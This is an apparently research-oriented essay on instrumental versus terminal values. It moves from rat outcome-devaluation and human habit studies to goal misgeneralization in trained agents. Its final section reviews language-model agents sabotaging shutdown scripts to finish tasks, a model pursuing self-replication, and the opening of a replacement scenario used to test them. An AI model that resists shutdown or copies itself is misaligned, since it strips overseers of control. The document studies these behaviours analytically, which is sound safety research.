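High stakes seem to favour both the stored value and a fresh calculation. They make an error in the stored value more harmful, but seizing power is also a high-stakes act, and there the fresh calculation is the one to distrust. I think high stakes are a good reason to think for longer, but not to act on the result. An agent that decides after more thought to hold back from something irreversible usually loses little. If it decides instead to break a well-tested rule in a way it can't undo, it should first get agreement from someone who has different interests and is likely to make different mistakes, and keep the rule if it can't get that agreement.

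Yudkowsky would not apply the human rule to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates. He argues that being corrupted by power is a biological adaptation, which wouldn't appear in a machine's code by itself. (He allows that a single AI among humans would have other considerations, such as whether people would learn from its example.) But this exemption depends on the estimates being well calibrated. The optimizer's curse affects any agent, evolved or not, that takes imperfect estimates at face value and picks the highest. One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* expected it to be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it. Training can also introduce biases, as with the game-playing agent whose learned reward function kept it on the top rung of a ladder. An AI with errors like these would have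 much the same reason as a person to follow some rules even when it calculates that breaking them would be better.

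## Experiments on habit and planning in animals and people

When the shop stops selling chocolate, a household robot that plans gives up the trip at once, while one with only stored values keeps driving. Psychologists use the same difference to find out how an animal makes its choices. In a method called outcome devaluation, they teach the animal to do something for a reward, make the reward unpleasant in another setting, and then test whether the animal still works for it. The action is goal-directed if the animal now works less, and a habit if it carries on as before.

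### Rats and spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test where pressing the lever produced no food, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls. The two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference can't come from simply having an aversion.

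The test leaves out the food because otherwise a rat would taste the spoiled food after each press, and its stored value for pressing would fall through trial and error. Without the food, a rat can press less than the controls only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing leads to this food and that this food is now unpleasant. In an example from *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned.

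Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats with moderate training pressed less after devaluation, but rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Later experiments repeated this finding many times, although the amount of practice isn't the only thing that matters. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. When pressing earned food during only half the tones, the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360. When pressing earned food during every tone, the rats formed habits too.

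Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can fully predict the reward. That would be sensible, since an agent has more reason to check its stored values when its predictions keep failing. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat's habitual behavior goal-directed again.

Other results don't fit a simple progression from planning to habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats ignored devaluation of the reward after two or eight training sessions but adjusted to it after 16. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice with long training kept pressing a lever for devalued food, but they licked less and checked for the food less often. The mice were acting partly on the food's old value and partly on its current one.

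When a reward loses its value, even a goal-directed rat doesn't always do less of every action that leads to it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made half the rats ill right after drinking sugar water and the other half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off it. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats made ill right away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much.

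In a follow-up, the experimenters made all the rats ill immediately, then let some of them taste the sugar water again before the test. The rats that tasted it again also did less of the first action. An agent that solved the Bellman equation again would have lowered the value of both actions as soon as the sugar water lost its value, just as the shopper stops wanting her keys when she stops wanting chocolate. These rats seem to have used a stored value for the sugar water, which they corrected only by tasting it.

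### How the brain might choose between planning and habit

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioural control*, propose that the brain has separate systems for planning and for stored values, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact about one outcome can change the value of everything that leads to it. But planning takes many steps, each of which can introduce errors. Stored values are easy to use but need a lot of experience to become accurate. Planning should therefore dominate early in training and habit later, as in Adams's rats. An overtrained rat has a precise estimate of what pressing is worth, and nothing in the test shows the rat that this estimate is out of date.

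*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) instead proposes that the brain weighs the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. This proposal is closer to the rule that an agent should recalculate only when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort of thinking.

Brain injuries in rats support the idea of two systems. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) recounts that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, fail to adjust when a reward changes. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part keep adjusting even after long training.

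The same paper describes a method between full planning and a single stored value. The agent stores how often each later state follows and multiplies these frequencies by the current rewards. The household robot might store that setting off by car leads to chocolate 75% of the time. If its owner stops wanting chocolate, the value of setting off drops to zero at once, without the robot simulating the trip. If the shop runs out, the 75% figure is wrong and the robot has to relearn it. An animal that passes the devaluation test therefore knows what its action leads to and what that result is now worth, but it may not be planning step by step.

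### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) looked for both kinds of control in people. Their 17 participants each played about 200 rounds of a game with two choices per round. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen with probability 0.7, and otherwise to the other symbol's screen. Each second screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances drifted slowly so that participants had to keep learning.

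Suppose the left symbol leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a pink one 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. A player picks left, lands on pink, and wins. If she just repeats choices that won, she will pick left again. But a planner knows that right is more likely to lead to pink. If the win raises the planner's estimate of pink's value by 0.1, her value for left rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and her value for right by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so she becomes more likely to switch to right.

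| What happened last round | Player using stored values | Player who plans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

People's choices showed both patterns. In the model that fitted best, the median player gave 61% of the weight to stored values and 39% to planning, with large differences between players. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Signals in the lower part of the striatum reflected both stored values and planning, although the researchers had expected them to reflect stored values alone. The signals reflected planning more strongly in players who planned more. This counts against a clean separation between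 the two systems.

Researchers disagree about what the two-stage task measures. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that small changes to the task's design can make a learner with no world model produce the pattern that supposedly identifies a planner. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) suggests that people may deliberately choose a whole sequence of actions and then carry it out as a unit. If so, a planner who repeats a winning pair of choices would look like someone using stored values at the first step.

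Some players may also have misunderstood the game. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023) used instructions from an earlier study. These instructions explained every element of the game through a story about magic carpets, and people in the earlier study who received them mostly planned. This suggests that many apparent habits in the game came from misunderstanding the rules.

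Confusion doesn't explain everything. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) reanalysed data from players who had been through a story of this kind and knew that an option's position on the screen didn't affect their chance of winning. They were still more likely to choose the same position after a win, so people apparently keep storing values for features they know are irrelevant.

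### Do people plan more when more is at stake?

The original game is poorly suited to answering this question, because planning earns players almost nothing extra. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) examined this problem in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, and others have since used a version in which planning earns more. In the new version, each round begins at one of two starting points, and both lead to the same pair of second screens. A planner who learns from one starting point that a screen gives a high reward can use this knowledge at the other, while a player with only stored values has to learn it separately at each.

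In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool, Gershman and Cushman then varied the size of the rewards. People planned more in the version of the task where planning was more accurate, especially when the rewards were larger. Where planning was no more accurate, larger rewards made no difference. The recalculation rule q × L > c implies this pattern. Larger rewards increase L, the loss from a wrong choice, but if planning wouldn't prevent any wrong choices, it has no benefit at any reward size. The same researchers also found evidence for the cost c in *Planning complexity registers as a cost in metacontrol* (2017), where people treated more complex planning as more costly.

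These results show that people adjust how much they plan, roughly in the right direction, but not that they calculate the value of planning each time. A player could have learned from experience that planning is worth the effort in one game but not in another.

### Failed attempts to create habits in people

If people form habits as rats do, long training should make them ignore devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009, in a study of 31 people who pressed buttons for snacks inside a brain scanner. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce the effect, all unsuccessful.

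In two of their experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise on one side of the body. The experimenters then disconnected one side, so pressing that pedal no longer did anything. In another experiment, people won different kinds of coin until a "stock market crash" made some kinds count against their score. The last two experiments repeated the snack study, in New York and Amsterdam, and made one snack less appealing by letting people eat as much of it as they wanted.

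For the Bayes factors below, a value of 4 means that the data are four times more likely if extra training has no effect on people's response to devaluation than if it has one. A value below 1 favours an effect.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
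| Winning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | 4.04 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

The noise experiment gives slight evidence of an effect, but the group with the most training didn't differ from the group with the least. In Amsterdam, people trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 for those trained for one day, but the two groups responded equally to devaluation.

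These null results were obtained under particular conditions, and de Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for them. People in a quiet laboratory may notice the change and override a habit they do have. The scanner in the 2009 study was noisy and perhaps stressful, which could have made this harder. Three days may also be too short to form a new habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average. Outside the laboratory, people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

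More recent experiments have had some success in inducing habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a game on their phones in daily life, and those who trained for longer responded less to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour. It had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and nobody has yet tested whether its measure predicts habits in everyday life.

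Continued responding after devaluation is also hard to interpret, because the person may have a strong habit or may be bad at planning. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task responded better to devaluation, while reliance on stored values made no difference. In the phone study, people who relied more on stored values were more goal-directed. A habit may therefore be something other than a stored estimate of value, perhaps a response that repetition strengthens whether or not it is rewarded.

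We can infer only a limited amount about other agents from these experiments, because the number of presses it takes to form a habit depends on the species and the task. A machine may also have nothing like the separate systems for habit and planning. But an experimenter can apply the devaluation test to any agent whose reward can lose its value without the agent having to try the old action again.

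### Working for points

People sometimes pursue a means more than its usefulness justifies, even in a new task where they have had no time to form a habit. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) studied tokens such as points and money, which people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want. In one experiment, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Someone who prefers vanilla has no reason to work the extra minute, but Hsee and colleagues found that people's choices can change when they earn points and exchange those for the reward.

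Suppose, as a made-up example, that the shorter job pays 10 points, which buy vanilla ice cream, and the longer one pays 20, which buy pistachio. The longer job now seems to pay twice as much for one more minute of work, although it leads to the same ice cream as before. Points can also make a gamble look safe if a job is certain to pay points but what they will buy depends on chance. They can hide diminishing returns when each extra hour earns the same number of points but those points buy less and less.

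Spiller and Ariely (2020) describe the effect as a focus on the medium beyond its consequences for what people finally consume. One explanation is that people come to want points for their own sake. Another is that they use a stored value, choosing the larger number because more points or money usually buy something better, without working out what it will buy this time. Both explanations predict that people will choose the longer job.

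Devaluation could help separate these explanations. If people kept working for points after learning that the points would buy nothing, that would be some evidence that they wanted the points themselves, though a strong habit could have the same effect. In the coin experiment by de Wit and colleagues, which came close to this test, people responded less for coins that had lost their value than for coins that kept it. That fits the stored-value explanation better, at least when someone announces the change and shows which coins it affects.

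Money is useful for a wide range of goals, so instrumental convergence implies that people will want it. Someone who accumulates money may have correctly reasoned that it will help them reach their goals, or may be choosing the larger number out of habit, and their behavior can look the same in both cases. To test instrumental convergence, an experimenter would have to give agents different goals and let them find their own means. The experiments with levers, coins and ice cream did not do this, because the experimenter chose both the reward and the action that earned it.

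## Experiments on trained artificial agents

Researchers who train an artificial agent choose its reward, can change one feature of its environment at a time, and can examine its internals after training. If they reward the agent only for reaching an end, they can test whether it pursues a means because it has worked out that the means leads to that end, or has come to pursue the means regardless of what it leads to.

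### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The maze contains keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

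In training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. If there are 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest. Langosco and colleagues then moved the trained agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. If there are 10 keys and 5 chests, the agent can use only 5 keys, so the other 5 have no instrumental value.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that worked out the value of keys from the number of chests would have stopped collecting once it had enough. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, leaving chests locked. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "routinely" put the keys first, but they give no rate.

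They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Under their formal definition, the agent's path must look more like that of a goal-directed policy than an arbitrary one, and its reward must be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low" formally. In the keys and chests experiment, an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest has lost only time, so whether it meets the definition depends on what counts as low. Rewards shrank by 0.1% per step, so a detour of 100 steps would reduce the reward for each chest it delayed by about 10%.

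The agent may have valued keys for their own sake, kept a stored value for keys from training, or learned to walk towards keys without assigning them any value. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes the last possibility more plausible. Their agents consist of an "actor," which picks the moves, and a "critic," which estimates the value function and guides the actor's training. In the platform game CoinRun, they trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic rated the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest rating to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor was not following the critic's stored values, so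 the key-collecting agent may not have been following stored values either.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result with shields as the means. An agent gathers apples in a world with monsters, and it can pick up shields. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agent did shift somewhat from shields to apples, so its behaviour was between the two goals. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore met situations with no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

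### How many examples training needs

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, but none in which collecting keys and opening chests call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to find out how many such levels are needed. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept overcollecting until the 10-key levels made up about 10% of the total. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem.

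A few such levels may not be enough. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and the two goals diverge in a share α of levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no greater than ε, it can end with this policy. At α = 1%, for example, the average loss is at most 0.01. This shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will.

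Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An agent that hoards keys has high regret when there are many keys and few chests, so a program that selects for high regret will keep giving it those levels. If training reduces the worst regret on any level to ε, the agent's average regret on any new mixture of the same levels will be at most ε.

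The method depends on knowing the best possible score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed that score exactly and let the program edit levels, the agent pursued the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one. They also tried estimating the best possible score with the highest score the agent had reached on the level. With this estimate, the level-editing program did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent seldom does well by chance where chests are scarce, so its poor scores there looked close to the best possible.

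Thorstad doubts that such failures will carry over to systems with much broader training. These experiments support him insofar as adding the right levels to training fixes the problem. But designers have to include situations where the means is no longer useful, and they may not know in advance what means the agent will learn to pursue for its own sake.

### Means that become ends through training

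In the keys and chests experiment, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. When the reward function is itself learned, it can also reward the means to a goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with a common method of learning rewards from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the one she prefers, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that gives the preferred clip a higher total.

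A person comparing clips also considers what will happen after they end. If one clip ends with the shopper at home with her keys and the other ends with her at home without them, the person compares values of 0.75 and 0.3. The method ignores everything after the clip, so it attributes the difference of 0.45 to a reward for having keys. Marklund and colleagues show that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In their three-state process, with a 1% chance of leaving the common state, an agent that maximises this reward stays at the means permanently whenever the end is worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can cause the same problem.

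Langosco and colleagues treat the human desires for food and love as substitutes for genetic fitness, which is what evolution selected for. They cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often achieve more of the true goal when they train on a substitute.

Arbital suggests that people have a separate drive to find things out because our ancestors spent a long time learning by reinforcement before they could reason about consequences. It accepts that some ways of developing AI could likewise produce a utility function with a separate term for a useful means. If the shopper doesn't have her keys, she has no reason to phone the shop, but a curious person might phone anyway.

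### What search adds to stored judgement

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had no separate planning step. A network with no memory took the screen image as input and produced a move. Many game-playing programs do have a planning step, and researchers can measure what it contributes by switching it off.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose each move, the program searches through many likely continuations, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and plays the move that comes out best.

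In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without search. It had 270 million parameters and learned from 10 million games to predict how Stockfish, a strong chess program that does search, would rate each move. They then entered it in a tournament with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
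|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess), choosing by its move probabilities | 1,620 | 2,502 |
| AlphaZero (chess), choosing by its position estimates | 1,853 | 2,502 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network (chess) | 2,299 | none |

The Go and chess ratings use separate scales, but on either one a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, AlphaGo Zero was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion in 2015, but with search it was stronger than every earlier version.

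The network's evaluations store the results of past calculations. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself with search, then adjusting the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated. Ruoss and colleagues' network stored the results of Stockfish's calculations in the same way, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online. An agent can therefore play very well from stored values if enough calculation has already gone into them.

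That network could fail to finish games it was winning easily. When several moves all led to a certain win, it gave them about the same top score, so it could switch from one winning plan to another on successive moves. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such cases.

Search helps a program find ways to reach its goal but does not change the goal. These programs aim to win because their designers defined winning by the rules of the game. A program that had learned to count keys as points would use search to collect keys more efficiently.

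### Networks that learn to plan

A network can also learn to plan without a built-in search procedure. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving.

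Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024) and found that the network had learned to gain time in difficult positions by moving in circles. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how the network uses that time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. The classifiers revealed plans that formed over several rounds of computation, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. Bush and colleagues could change what the agent did by altering the activity to represent a different plan, so the plans influence its moves. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of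 the mechanism. The strength of the activity behind each part of a plan works rather like a value, and it determines which of two competing routes the network keeps.

Networks that play chess "without search" may also look ahead internally, so their ratings may not measure stored judgement alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the network's best move two turns ahead from its activity with 92% accuracy.

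Training can evidently produce agents that work backward from a goal to the means of reaching it. This happened in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes boxes by habit soon gets stuck. In the keys-and-chests environment, by contrast, training never penalised an agent for seeking extra keys, so the agent did not need to connect keys with chests. An agent that plans well can still have the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner.

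### Are learned values one thing or many?

Researchers disagree about what results like these imply about trained agents' values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, mainly as an account of human values. A shard is a piece of learned computation that becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. For example, a baby who gets juice after reaching for it develops a juice shard that becomes active when juice is nearby. According to this theory, a person or a trained agent has many shards, and different shards guide behaviour in different situations. They needn't add up to a single utility function. The key collector would have a shard for keys and another for chests, and its behaviour would depend on what was in front of it.

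Mini and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They examined one of the cheese-seeking networks, which had been trained with the cheese near the top right corner. Depending on the layout of the maze, the agent went to either the cheese or the corner. They found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly steer the agent to other places by changing the activity in those parts. The network seems to have had two separate goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

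These networks are small, however. A reader commenting under *shard theory is it true for humans* thinks the theory is right about very basic systems but wonders whether larger ones, running for longer, would develop higher-level goals. The evidence on planning doesn't settle this. *Context-dependent consequentialism* distinguishes an agent that pursues one fixed goal in every context from an agent that skilfully pursues goals that depend on the context. A network that plans in Sokoban could be either kind.

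Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a sharp line between terminal and instrumental values. He compares values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change because they came early and so much now depends on them. Calling them evolution's terminal genes would correctly predict that other genes will adapt to suit them, even though chlorophyll is not a goal of evolution. Ngo thinks that human values develop similarly. Early values lead to strategies, which become hard to change and produce strategies of their own. We could then describe a person by which values have power over which others, without labelling any of them terminal.

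This fits the key collector, whose strategy persisted after it stopped being useful. As a general account, it predicts too much hardening, since many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, and people can love something the first time they try it. We can also still apply the test from the shopping trip, which is whether someone stops wanting a thing when she learns that it no longer leads to anything else she wants. A value can pass this test in some situations and fail it in others, so the distinction may be blurred in practice, but the two extremes still predict different behaviour.

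John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) think the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is real and important for safety. They argue that an agent pursuing an instrumental goal will avoid undermining its other goals, because each is only one part of a larger plan. In their example, a cook who needs cocoa for a cake won't smash the eggs to get it. A terminal goal has no such limits, so once the cake is done, the cook doesn't care if the oven melts. They ask whether designers could build an agent with only instrumental goals.

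The argument holds for agents that keep checking whether their means serve their ends. Even then, a cook protects the eggs only because they are needed for the cake, so a paperclip maker's instrumental goals would lead it to protect only the rest of its paperclip plan. The keys-and-chests result also shows that training an agent to pursue an end can leave it pursuing a means even when that means no longer serves the end. The agent then lacks the restraint that made pursuing the means safe.

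### How to tell these views apart

More training in mazes with spare keys would not reveal whether the agent values keys terminally, because training can change a terminal value as easily as a stored instrumental value. A better experiment would leave the network's weights unchanged and edit its internal representations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. If researchers could find where the network represents the remaining chests, they could edit that representation to indicate that none were left. An agent that derives the value of keys from chests should then stop collecting keys at once. If it continues, it values keys independently of chests, a possibility that both Ngo's account and Arbital's remark about separate drives allow. This experiment would resemble outcome devaluation, except that it would change the agent's beliefs about the world instead of how much it values the reward.

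Researchers could test shard theory by measuring how many extra steps an agent will walk for a key and for a chest in many kinds of maze. If the agent has a single utility function that includes keys, it should trade keys against chests at a steady rate, after adjusting for what each key can still unlock. A rate that changes with the colour of the walls, or with whether a chest is in view, would favour shard theory. Testing Wentworth and Lorell's claim requires a maze in which the quickest way to a key destroys a chest that the agent could otherwise open. An agent that wants the key only as a means to open chests should take the longer way round.

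## Language-model agents in tests and in use

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. People give it goals in ordinary words, so an experimenter can assign one model many goals and see which means it picks. But because the model learned from human writing and takes instructions in words, its behaviour may have explanations that don't apply to a rat or a maze-walking network.

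### What would show an instrumental motive

Suppose an agent disables the command that would switch it off. If it does this to finish its task, it should do it less often when staying on no longer helps with the task, or when it believes that staying on no longer helps. Outcome devaluation tests a rat's lever-pressing in much the same way. The experimenter compares two rates, keeping everything else as similar as possible:

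P(resists | staying on helps) − P(resists | staying on doesn't help)

In a hypothetical example, an agent that resists in 60% of runs when its task is unfinished and in 5% when it is finished is mostly protecting the task. If it resists in 60% of runs either way, the unfinished task doesn't explain its resistance.

There are at least three other explanations. Human writing includes many stories about machines that refuse to die, and a model may be continuing such a story. It may misread conflicting instructions. Or its training may have rewarded it for getting around obstacles, so it now does this whether or not it helps.

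| Explanation | If the means stops helping | What else should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental motive | The behaviour stops | New goals, or new beliefs about what helps |
| Imitating text | It may continue | A scene that looks less like a familiar story |
| Misread instructions | It may continue | Clearer wording |
| Habit from training | It continues, at least at first | Different training |

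Several of these can be true at once. A model that imitates a goal-directed character well enough will also pass the test, because the character would stop too.

In 2025, He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for comparing models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human ratings of their answers. In one of their early cases, a model with the goal of making money pursued self-replication. We would expect this from Bostrom's list, since extra copies could help the model make money. But counting such cases can't show whether a model pursues copying as a means to its goal or imitates a story from its training data, unless the experimenter also runs a version of the task in which copying is useless.

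### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through simple problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

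Several models from 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to complete a task. Behaviour differed greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction doesn't make staying on any more useful, so at least part of the variation must come from how models handle instructions.

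Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in 2025 with a similar set-up. They counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, without first looking around or trying to save its answers. The table shows how often models complied, with about 1,000 runs per condition for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 500 each for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
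|---|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% | – |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% | – |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

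The last condition comes closest to devaluation, because shutdown can't interfere with the task once the answers are in. No model resisted in this condition. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with 500 runs. A model that valued its own operation for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes their argument the same way in a write-up of an attempt to replicate Palisade's set-up. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included statements that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 33% of the failures without a warning, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message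 was part of the real challenge. Failures were much rarer with a warning, but 89% of them included this speculation.

Palisade's researchers largely agreed about the motive, replying that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive. But in their own tests, clearer instructions reduced the resistance without always removing it, even when the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had used.

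Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning can both contribute to shutdown resistance. If a user asks a model to solve some problems and also to allow shutdown, the model has to decide how much weight to give each request. If it gives most weight to the problems, staying on is a means of solving them. Telling it that shutdown comes first changes its goal, so the best action changes too. Perfect compliance with the clearer instructions is therefore evidence against a strong terminal value for survival, but not against an instrumental one. The runs in which Gemini suspected a puzzle are harder to interpret, because it may have thought the task was to get past the shutdown.

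People disagreed about how reassuring these results are. One view is that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can add a rule that shutdown always comes first, and a more capable model should understand the rule better. The opposing view is that an agent with no lasting wish to survive could still rediscover in every new task that staying on is useful, and that developers can't list in advance all the other unwanted means an agent might find useful. The experiments support the first view for shutdown, in the models and set-up that DeepMind tested. They don't show whether a rule about shutdown would also stop an agent from, say, collecting passwords it might need.

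*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the thirteen models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. This seems a fair reading of how often models resist, but even rare resistance can reveal why a model resists if the experiment also includes runs in which resisting would achieve nothing.

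### A replacement with the same goals

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models from several developers by placing them in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive is about to replace it with another AI system, and it also finds evidence that he is having an affair. The experimenters varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the company threatened to replace the model.

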